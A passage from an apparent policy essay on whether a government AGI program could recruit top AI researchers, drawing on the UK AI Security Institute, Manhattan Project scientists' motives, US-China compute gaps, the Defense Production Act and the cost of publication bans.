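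AISI also needed an exception to the normal hiring rules. Candidates at this level expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, let AISI make a limited number of appointments without the usual open competition if it interviewed candidates thoroughly and reported what it did. The Commission raised the limit as the arrangement proved successful.

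### What drew researchers to it

Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives the fullest account of anyone's reasons. He had worked on AI for ten years, and this was his first government job. He thought that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate when market pressure pushed them toward speed. Technical people working close to policy were especially scarce, so he expected to have more influence at AISI than on a lab's safety team. All but one of the many people he consulted agreed.

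He was also uneasy doing safety research inside a company day to day, because it speeds up AI development as well as making AI safer, though he thought the benefits often outweighed the risks.

The essay is a recruiting pitch on AISI's own website, but Irving took much the same view as he was leaving. In *Reflections on AISI*, on his personal site, he called it his favorite job to date and stood by his original reasons for joining. He was still recruiting, though, and invited experienced readers to apply for his old job. He admitted one mistake, which was assuming that most of the safety research he cared about would fit better inside an AI company. He came to think that independent groups had far more room for it than he had realized.

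Irving was motivated mainly by the mission. He joined AISI because it was part of the government, and he valued the government's power to affect how AI turned out. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, so patriotism can't explain its recruiting in general. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI puts influence on how governments handle AI first, and also promises early access to unreleased models, plenty of compute, freedom from product pressure and chances to publish. CSET's respondents picked much the same attractions from their list.

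### How long people stay

Irving started in April 2024 and announced about two years later that he was leaving. He gave family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to continue the same mission by starting a nonprofit for alignment research. By his account, nothing had gone wrong in government.

Yarin Gal, a research director, has also left. Leung has stayed, and became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has changed directors more often. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over from Oliver Ilott on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and startup founder, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute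 adds new executives to top team* (2026).

There is no public figure for how long the average researcher stays, and AISI is only three years old, so nobody can have stayed longer than that. Some turnover is probably intended, because the Civil Service Commission describes its exemptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period. Two years is a reasonable stint for someone who tests models and advises ministers. Leaving after two years would be more disruptive in a program trying to train a frontier model, where a departing team leader might take away knowledge that nobody else had.

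### Why AISI is an imperfect model

AISI tests other people's models, studies their risks and tells governments what it finds, but it does not try to build AGI. Irving went there partly to stop contributing to faster AI development, and joining a state AGI program would mean contributing to it again. Other safety researchers may feel differently, but recruits who joined to check on the companies would not necessarily help the government compete with them.

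Working conditions would change as well. AISI's technical staff can publish and collaborate with outsiders, and the 2026 advertisement required only a basic background check, with a preference for people who could pass a counterterrorism check. A secret AGI program would have to withdraw much of this. But it would have its own models, whereas AISI has no legal right to see the companies' models and depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days.

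In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, advertised a permanent post for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000. This is a closer British comparison, since the work is nearer than AISI's to what a state AGI program would do. The pay is below AISI's highest level. If someone senior left a frontier lab for a post like this, it would be better evidence than anything AISI has done, though one appointment would still be far short of a few hundred.

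### Hiring experts in a crisis

Patriotism might motivate researchers more in an emergency, when those who would normally ignore a government recruiter could feel that they ought to help. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), suggests that the US government could waste much of that goodwill. The report draws on interviews with people in government, industry, academia and nonprofits about how the United States would bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis.

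Most of the relevant experts work outside government, and even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information can take six months to over a year. Besides the citizenship requirement, the rules on past drug use may exclude or discourage people, particularly in Silicon Valley.

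People from frontier labs also hold shares or options in companies that the government's decisions could affect. Conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell, which is a lot to ask of someone who plans to help for a few months. One existing scheme lets the government borrow staff and share the cost with their employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, where many of the best-qualified people work. The companies may not want to lend experts they would need in the same crisis.

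LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Members would go through vetting in advance, train together and keep their normal jobs until the government called them up, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Researchers could act on a sense of duty without giving up a career at a lab. A reserve could help with an attack or an accident, but an AGI program would need people full-time for years. LawAI doubts that the government could employ even crisis specialists full-time. It judges that keeping hundreds of them on staff at competitive salaries would cost too much and would probably be impossible under existing pay limits.

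## Does fear of a rival bring scientists in, and does it keep them?

A hostile state close to building AGI would be an emergency of the kind that might send researchers to a government recruiter. Fear of a rival demands less idealism than public service does, because someone can distrust the government, hate the weapon and still conclude that helping to build it is the lesser evil. The reasoning has four steps, and different evidence would defeat each one:

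1. *The technology is possible.* A proof that it can't work would settle the matter, and good evidence that it is decades away would do nearly as well.
2. *A hostile state is building it and could finish first.* This fails if the rival has given up, never seriously started or lacks the materials.
3. *Whoever finishes first gains a decisive advantage.* This fails if the loser can catch up before the winner has done much with its lead, or can still deter an attack with the weapons it already has.
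4. *Helping one's own state is therefore the lesser evil.* This fails if that state would misuse the technology, if its program would spur the rival on, or if the scientist's help would make no difference.

A scientist who accepts all four has a strong reason to join, but only while the facts support it. A single intelligence report about the rival could remove that reason, though it wouldn't remove a taste for interesting problems.

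### The German bomb

In 1939 scientists raised the alarm with the government. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, all refugees from Hungary, persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard drafted the letter and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it that October, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939) contained little news about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Einstein thought a bomb was conceivable but far from certain, and possibly too heavy for an aircraft. These hints were enough to make the refugee scientists act, because they knew what the German government was like, but the US government was slower. Aschenbrenner,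 who sees a parallel with AI, recounts in *Situational Awareness* that Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, both joined and left the bomb project because of Germany. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he recalled realizing early in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and agonizing for months over whether to work on it. His old professor in Poland wouldn't advise him, but said he would not do such work himself. After Germany overran Poland within weeks, Rotblat decided that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

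Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and soon doubted that Germany could match the enormous American effort in the middle of a war. In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. In October James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that according to intelligence the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

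Accounts differ on what Chadwick knew. A 2005 letter in The New York Review of Books, by someone who had corresponded with Rotblat, attributes his knowledge to evidence that an American intelligence mission gathered in Strasbourg late that year. The historian Martin Sherwin, who conducted the interview, was surprised that anyone had known by October. Either way, Chadwick told Rotblat something most of the staff had no way to find out. Sherwin remembered the physicist Philip Morrison saying he was still trying to work out German supply movements until quite late. Some of the staff may have kept working because nobody had told them they were not in a race with Germany.

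A secret AGI program could easily repeat this. Compartmentalization would normally keep intelligence about the rival from the people training the models, so researchers who joined out of fear could not check whether they still had reason to be afraid.

### Why almost everyone stayed

The Nuclear Museum calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Richard Feynman stayed. In BBC Horizon's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981), he said that he had joined because the Germans were a danger, and that when Germany fell it never occurred to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral. He explained that once people have decided to do such a project, they keep working to make it succeed.

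*Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Los Alamos staff were also rushing to assemble the bombs, and that few asked whether they should continue, although it was widely known that Japan lacked the resources to make one.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat reports the reasons his colleagues gave him for staying, some before he announced that he was leaving and some much later. The most common was curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide. He was writing forty years later, as the man who had left, and may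 have been hard on those who stayed, though Feynman, who stayed, was just as hard on himself.

Loyalty to colleagues probably also kept scientists on the project, though Rotblat doesn't list it. Feynman remembered everyone working very hard together, and anyone who left in the last months would have been walking out on that group. When Rotblat left, security officers insisted that he keep his reasons secret, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore did nothing to make others reconsider.

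Officials had rivals other than Germany in mind. In March 1945, Groves and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead, according to Groves's record of the conversation, quoted by Byers. Japan was still fighting, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that having the bomb might make the Russians more manageable.

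### Second thoughts in Chicago

The scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had solved most of their main problems by then, and they had more time to think. In July 1945 Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, asked the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, to poll them on how to use the bomb. There were about 250 scientists, of whom 150 answered, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave Compton these counts:

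| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
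| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

So 72 percent wanted a demonstration and another chance to surrender before full use, but 87 percent chose an option that eventually allowed full use. "Military demonstration" is vague, and some voters may have taken it to mean an attack on a real target. Nobody asked them whether the work should continue.

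In the same month, Szilard and 69 colleagues, including Wigner, signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They wrote that the original reason for their work was fear of an atomic attack on America, a danger that Germany's defeat had averted. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

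The petition is good evidence that fear of Germany had been a real motive, because once that fear ended, its signers said so and changed their demands. But they had stayed on the project and had little influence on what happened next. A panel of four leading project scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the bomb.

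Someone who joined an AGI program because of China could end up in the same position. A recruit would be sensible to decide beforehand what news would be a reason to leave, and to ask how staff would hear it.

### The same fear on the other side

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, turned down invitations to join the Soviet atomic project in 1946 and 1947 because he preferred fundamental physics, according to *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In 1948 the authorities assigned his mentor, Igor Tamm, to hydrogen bomb research, and Sakharov went with the group. In memoirs quoted in AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he wrote that he had no real choice about joining but worked hard of his own accord. He found the physics superb, but his certainty that the work was indispensable mattered most. Fear of the other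 side wasn't why Sakharov joined, but it helped to make him work hard once he was there.

In an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, Sakharov said he had no doubt that a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for the world balance of power. He believed in parity, meaning that neither side should be able to threaten the other without risking the same in return. He later called his position at the time practically a mirror image of Teller's. Both men could be sincere, and each man's work gave the other more reason to fear.

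Parity is a different argument from the one about a decisive advantage, and it could lead an American AI researcher to a different conclusion. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others wants to reach it first by as much as possible. A believer in parity would worry about a monopoly in anyone's hands, and has less reason to help a country that is already ahead. (Such a person might even sympathize with a Chinese researcher trying to catch up, which no American recruiter would want to hear.)

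Sakharov stayed in secret work for twenty years, partly from inertia, according to AIP's *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*. In 1962 he threatened to resign over a test explosion he considered useless and deadly. The minister replied that nobody was holding him by the throat, and the test went ahead. Sakharov lost his access to secret work in 1968, when his political essay appeared abroad. Late in life he still thought the balance of terror might have helped prevent a third world war, but he was not at all sure.

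### The argument applied to AI

Aschenbrenner makes the full case for fearing a rival in Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after AGI. He thinks it could make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of months might decide a war. He expects the Chinese state to mount a formidable effort of its own or steal the American models. He also argues that a safe lead would give researchers time to deal with dangerous models. He wants the option to "spend some of our lead" on a delay, which competing companies would find hard to do.

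Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for democratic leadership in AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his plan, a coalition of democracies would get ahead, perhaps only for a while, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then use the threat of its military superiority and the offer of a share in AI's benefits to bring other countries in. The plan doesn't require researchers to leave private labs such as Amodei's. Much of it depends on chips, and a government can restrict chip exports without hiring AI researchers.

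One reply is that racing creates the danger it is meant to counter. If the US government moved several hundred researchers into a secret facility, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that the purpose was peaceful. They would probably speed up their own work, and Americans would cite this as proof that they had been right to start. Developers in a hurry would also have less time for safety. In the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists at Chicago similarly warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race and ruin the chances of international control.

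Supporters of a race answer that the rival will pursue AGI anyway. According to AIP, Soviet leaders, unlike American ones, needed no persuading to build the hydrogen bomb, which gives this argument some support. The disagreement is about how much China's effort depends on what America does, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows that with much confidence.

Another reply is that fear can rest on poor intelligence. Rotblat recalled Chadwick telling him about strange German structures on the coast, which intelligence officers suspected were for bombarding London with radioactive material. Rotblat worked out that Germany couldn't make nearly enough of it. Information about Chinese AI is patchy too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better reporting the US government cannot know how China is using computing power, and expresses the hope that Washington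 secretly has a credible estimate. A government could also underestimate its rival, and a country that ignored a real race might lose it. That risk can justify joining on weak evidence, as Rotblat did in 1939, but the chance of error in either direction is also a reason to keep checking the evidence.

### How far behind is China?

The best public comparison of models uses open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they took to match scores the best closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and America's Amazon Ergo was 177. At Kimi's launch, according to Willison, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it two points above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, by three points. The gap is wider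 in cybersecurity, where China's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Barry's measure, is six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

China is much further behind in computing power. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects about 141,000 by early 2028.

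The gap is clearest in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and gets nearly 3 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but the advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times. Together, these figures mean Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, and would produce roughly 100 times as much in 2028. China also gets chips from other sources, so its overall gap is smaller.

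One reason for alarm is that Chinese labs have come within about three months of the leaders with far less hardware. If Aschenbrenner is right that months could be decisive, a 93-day lead is very thin, and a stolen model could erase it immediately. Someone less worried would answer that matching a result is easier than achieving it first, and that a country with an equally good model but few chips could run far fewer copies of it.

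Raschka's comparison covers only released models, and either country may have much better unreleased ones. The gap could also be larger than the three-month lag in test scores suggests, because the tests miss some abilities. On balance, the figures support protecting American models from theft more than they support the belief that China is about to win. They are no evidence that moving researchers from companies into government would widen the lead.

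### Researchers from the rival country, or from neither

Some of the people most afraid of Germany had fled it or its allies, and a Chinese-born researcher with bad memories of the Chinese state might find an appeal to beat China just as convincing. But while the Nazis had driven Einstein out, many Chinese-born AI researchers went abroad to study or for better jobs, and still have parents and friends in China. They may worry that a recruiter who talks about beating China will soon ask about their relatives, and past investigations of Chinese-born scientists give them reason to.

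There seems to be no public survey of how Chinese-born researchers feel about the argument that the US must compete with China. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) describes the contest between Beijing and Washington as increasingly a battle over researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. If so, an appeal that put off Chinese-born researchers might lose the program some applicants, and any who went back to China would be helping the rival.

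Rotblat, a Pole, worked on the bomb because he feared Germany, and had no wish to help America dominate the Soviet Union afterward. The wartime agreement between Britain and America allowed only British subjects on the British team, so the authorities quickly naturalized several foreign scientists. Rotblat refused because he meant to go home to Poland, and Groves made an exception for him. When he asked to leave, security officers produced a thick dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was made up. Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists who accepted British citizenship, was a Soviet spy.

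A Canadian or Indian researcher today might similarly want to keep China from dominating AI without wanting America to dominate it instead. Amodei's coalition of democracies should appeal to such people more than a national victory would, and Aschenbrenner also imagines a coalition. The appeal of a coalition would depend on whether the allies had a real say, since a promise to share benefits later is hard to enforce.

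### Does the argument favor the state over a lab?

A physicist who stayed in a university teaching job in 1942 was doing little to stop a German bomb, but a researcher at an American frontier lab today is already helping to keep the United States ahead of China, and may hear the same warnings about China from the head of the company. Joining a state program would move that researcher from one American team to another, at much lower pay and probably after months of waiting for a clearance.

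Fear of a rival is therefore a reason to join the state program only if the government can do something useful that the labs can't. Aschenbrenner thinks it can keep out Chinese spies, combine the labs' chips and researchers, and delay a risky model without losing the lead to a domestic competitor. These are serious advantages, but the government could provide some of them without employing the researchers, for instance by having security services guard the existing labs. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently, and argues mainly that startups would be worse.

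Researchers might also question the motives of those who warn them about a rival. A lab head who warns about China owns shares that gain value if the company succeeds, and officials who give the same warning may want bigger budgets. A government could make its warning more credible by showing recruits the intelligence behind it, but most recruits could see it only after getting a clearance, by which time they would have largely made up their minds.

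Proof that China had stolen a leading American model would probably change many minds, and Aschenbrenner thinks such a discovery could trigger a state project. Until then, fear of a rival is likely to be more persuasive to capable people outside the frontier labs, such as professors, engineers in other industries and researchers who have retired rich. They aren't yet contributing to the American lead, so they would add to it by joining.

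## Would privileged access to compute attract researchers?

Most professors and other researchers outside the frontier labs lack the chips to train large models. A state AGI program could offer them compute, meaning time on those chips, which would let them test more ideas and test them at larger scale. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and often the only way to find out is to train the large one.

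In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers can need a lot of it even when final training runs aren't enormous. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan credits better algorithms, but finding them takes a great many experiments.

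Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine, borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labor and C is the compute available for experiments. Dividing by L gives the progress per researcher, which is proportional to (C/L)^0.45. Someone who moved to a place with a tenth as much compute per researcher would get about 35 percent as much done, as if the working week had shrunk to less than two days. The exponents are rough, and the model describes a whole lab better than any one person.

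In this model, labor includes work done by AI. As AI writes more of the code, researchers can try more ideas. Tadepalli argues that this gives a lab a strong incentive to expand its compute in proportion. If so, access to compute probably attracts researchers more now than it did a few years ago.

Recruiting shows some signs that access to compute attracts researchers. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the researchers he was hiring for Meta wanted to manage as few people and have as many chips as possible, though he had an interest in promoting Meta's supply of chips. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, said when he left in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and he soon joined Anthropic. His main complaint was about OpenAI's priorities, so compute was at most part of his reason for moving.

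### What researchers said in 2022

The main survey on the subject gives less reason to think compute would attract researchers. In the summer of 2022 CSET asked American AI researchers what limited their work, and published the results as *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), CSET compiled a list of about 31,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or held AI jobs in industry. Only 410 completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

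Ninety percent of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and a fifth would buy compute first. Over the previous two years, 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, although 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

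Academics differed from industry staff less than is usually assumed. They spent less money on compute but reported about as many hours of chip time on their most demanding project. These hours don't account for chip speed, so industry may still have had much more computing power. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had outgrown their access, but the difference in how worried the two groups were about the future was not statistically significant. Most academics did not regard compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

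These answers probably understate how much compute matters, because researchers choose projects that suit the compute they have. One respondent wrote of deliberately choosing work that a lack of compute would not block, and of having several lifetimes' worth of such work. Someone like that has little reason to join a state program for its chips. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about it, especially those in academia, and were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. They are a small minority of AI researchers, but a state program would want to recruit from that minority.

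The survey was also done before ChatGPT, when far fewer researchers worked on large language models. An undated but apparently more recent survey by Prolific, *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, found that 15 percent named compute and other resources as the biggest bottleneck in safety work. Twice as many named human feedback, but Prolific sells human feedback, so it has an interest in that ranking.

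### What a government could offer

In open competition with private labs, a state program would have to offer researchers comparable compute, which is hard because the labs spend so much on it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure is almost six times the $1.7 billion its staff cost in one quarter, though customers use a large part of the compute.

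The US government's nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, but only part of its $5 billion pays for computers. Microsoft is adding $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The White House also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office whose work would include building AI supercomputers, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. By mid-2026 the House was signaling that it would leave the money out. Fortune reported in October 2026 on capital spending plans at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaling about $740 billion for the year.

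| Who is paying | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and AI credits for Genesis researchers | $40 million over three years |
| US government (requested) | Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing | $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027 |
| US government | All Genesis commitments | More than $5 billion |
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion in one quarter |
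| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | All capital spending | About $740 billion in 2026 |

At its current rate Anthropic spends $1.2 billion in about eleven days.

The gap is smaller per researcher, because a state AGI program might have only a few hundred researchers. If 300 people shared $1.2 billion of compute a year, each would have $4 million worth. Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year on compute per employee. By Greenblatt's formula, going from $7.5 million to $4 million would reduce a researcher's output by about a quarter. This is only a rough guide, since Anthropic's customers use some of its compute and many of its employees do no research. The total still matters, because the program couldn't run an experiment that needs more chips than it has.

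The government's machines vary widely in size. The National AI Research Resource pilot lends federal computing to American researchers, and CSET estimated that the pilot's first six resources totaled 3.77 exaflops, or about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If one team had all of that capacity and used 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two years. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Solstice, a supercomputer planned for Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 of its newer Blackwell chips. A machine that large could finish the same run in about two weeks.

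So the Energy Department could plausibly house a serious training effort if it gave one team most of a flagship machine. It currently divides its machines among many projects. Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer, began work in November 2026 and powers projects ranging from fusion research to weather prediction, according to the headline of Amir (2026), *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. The NNSA, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, plans two more machines at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026). The first round of funding opened the department's shared computing platform to 342 organizations, as GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports. Taking the machines away from the scientists who use them would antagonize many of the people the AGI program might want to hire.

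Private clusters also grow faster than public budgets. Anthropic's compute spending has been increasing about fourfold a year, so a government that matched it today but had to wait a year for its next appropriation would by then be spending only about a quarter as much as Anthropic. Five of the 85 CSET respondents who commented on a national computing resource doubted that the government would keep it accessible, supported and up to date.

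Researchers plainly want what Genesis offers. It drew more than 5,000 proposals, the largest response in the Energy Department's history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects. But applicants wanted grants as well as supercomputer time, and they could keep their university jobs. An AGI program that required academics to move would therefore have to offer them considerably more compute than Genesis does.

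In open competition, compute would mostly attract academics who already use a lot of it, and perhaps researchers at small companies. Many of them could do excellent work on a large cluster, but few have trained a frontier model. Most researchers who have trained one already have access to large clusters where they work.

### If the government took the chips

If the government made itself the only place with enough compute for frontier work, the state program could look far more attractive without offering better chips or conditions. Researchers at private labs could no longer do frontier work there, so they would compare the program with smaller experiments, a job abroad or retirement.

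*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The government would make companies accept its contracts and control who else received computing resources. If it took enough of those resources, nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, although the labs would remain private companies.

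*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis of the Pentagon's threat to use the Act against the company, distinguishes two powers. The first lets the government require a supplier to fill its orders before anyone else's, and the government uses it regularly, including for software. The doubts mostly concern the second, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. The government used this power to ration metals such as copper and aluminum during the Korean War, but according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, it has hardly used it since.

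Queue-jumping alone might get the program a large share of new chips and would slow the labs down, but the labs could still train on the chips they already had. To stop that, the government would need the allocation power or a new law.

A common objection to using the Act on AI companies is that it is unclear whether the government can demand a product that a company doesn't make, such as a retrained model. This objection is weaker for compute, because cloud companies already rent out chips and chipmakers already sell them.

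Courts might still object to the purpose. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court is skeptical when the executive claims vast powers under ambiguous laws, and deciding who in America may train advanced AI would be a vast power. Rozenshtein thinks demands become harder to defend the further they go beyond priority access to existing products. When he wrote in February 2026, the Act was due to expire that September, so a president could use it after that only if Congress renewed it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the plan's feasibility is contested, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

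The government would also have to pay for the compute. Under the Act's regulations, a supplier can normally refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Requisition would give the program priority, but Congress would still have to provide the billions of dollars needed. A president might avoid some of the legal trouble by only threatening to use the Act. Baker notes that having a power can be enough to get a result through consultation, and a cloud company with large federal contracts might well prefer to cooperate.

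Even if the state successfully requisitioned compute, some researchers would not join. Rich researchers could wait it out, and others would resent the program for ending their old work. The state's monopoly would also weaken over time if researchers keep finding ways to train good models with less compute, because more of the interesting work would fit on whatever chips remain in private hands.

### Data and models that nobody else has

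A state program could also offer access to resources other than compute. IFP lists unique datasets, classified research and instruments such as particle accelerators among the federal government's strengths. These would appeal most to scientists who apply AI to a particular field, such as nuclear physicists, who may be unable to get the relevant data anywhere else. Weapons data is less obviously useful to someone trying to build a general system, and a recruiter could not show classified data to a candidate without a clearance.

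Access to the most capable AI models is a stronger attraction, but for now it favors the labs. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speedup to help from AI (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in compute for experiments. On either estimate, researchers who left would lose access to a valuable tool as well as to the lab's chips, unless the state had models as good as the lab's or could make the lab share them.

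People who evaluate AI from outside the labs have less access to models. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and saw performance data for unreleased models. But it had no unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A government with a legal right to inspect every lab's internal models could offer evaluators access they can't get now. It could do this through a testing body like the UK's AI Security Institute, without building AGI itself.

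The labs may offer privileged access to compute before a state program does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. An evaluator with this access could study the most capable systems without a security clearance or a government salary, although Anthropic could presumably withdraw it.

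## How much do secrecy and publication bans deter?

Academics are the most likely to join a state AGI program for its chips, but a ban on publishing would also hurt their careers the most. A professor who spent four years on secret work would return with a four-year gap in their publication record. Many researchers at frontier labs already publish little of their main work, so a ban would affect them less.

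### What publication does for a scientist

A scientist who publishes first gets the credit. The sociologist Robert Merton observed that scientists can claim a discovery only by giving it away. Under a publication ban, the credit goes to whoever later makes the same discovery and is free to publish it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, devised a form of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method a few years later, and it is still known by their initials, RSA. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in December 1997, a month after the death of James Ellis, the colleague whose idea Cocks had built on.

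Papers also show employers what a researcher can do, which may be one reason Stern's biologists accepted lower pay to publish. After secret work, a candidate can offer little more than a job title and references from former colleagues, who must follow the same secrecy rules.

Publication also exposes mistakes. Referees catch some, but others surface only when outsiders try to use a result and can't make it work. A secret program has only its own staff to check results, and they share a boss and probably many assumptions. A flawed test of whether a model is safe could go unnoticed much longer there.

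And many scientists simply like adding to what everyone knows. A ban postpones that satisfaction, possibly until after they are dead.

### Apple and Google DeepMind

Apple kept its AI research almost entirely secret until 2016. In 2015, academics told Bloomberg that this was putting off strong candidates. In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor whom Apple had just hired to run its AI research, announced at a major machine-learning conference that the company's researchers could now publish. The first paper appeared within weeks, and Apple started an online machine-learning journal in 2017. Apple values secrecy, so it presumably had a good reason to give some of it up. But it released no figures on hiring before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

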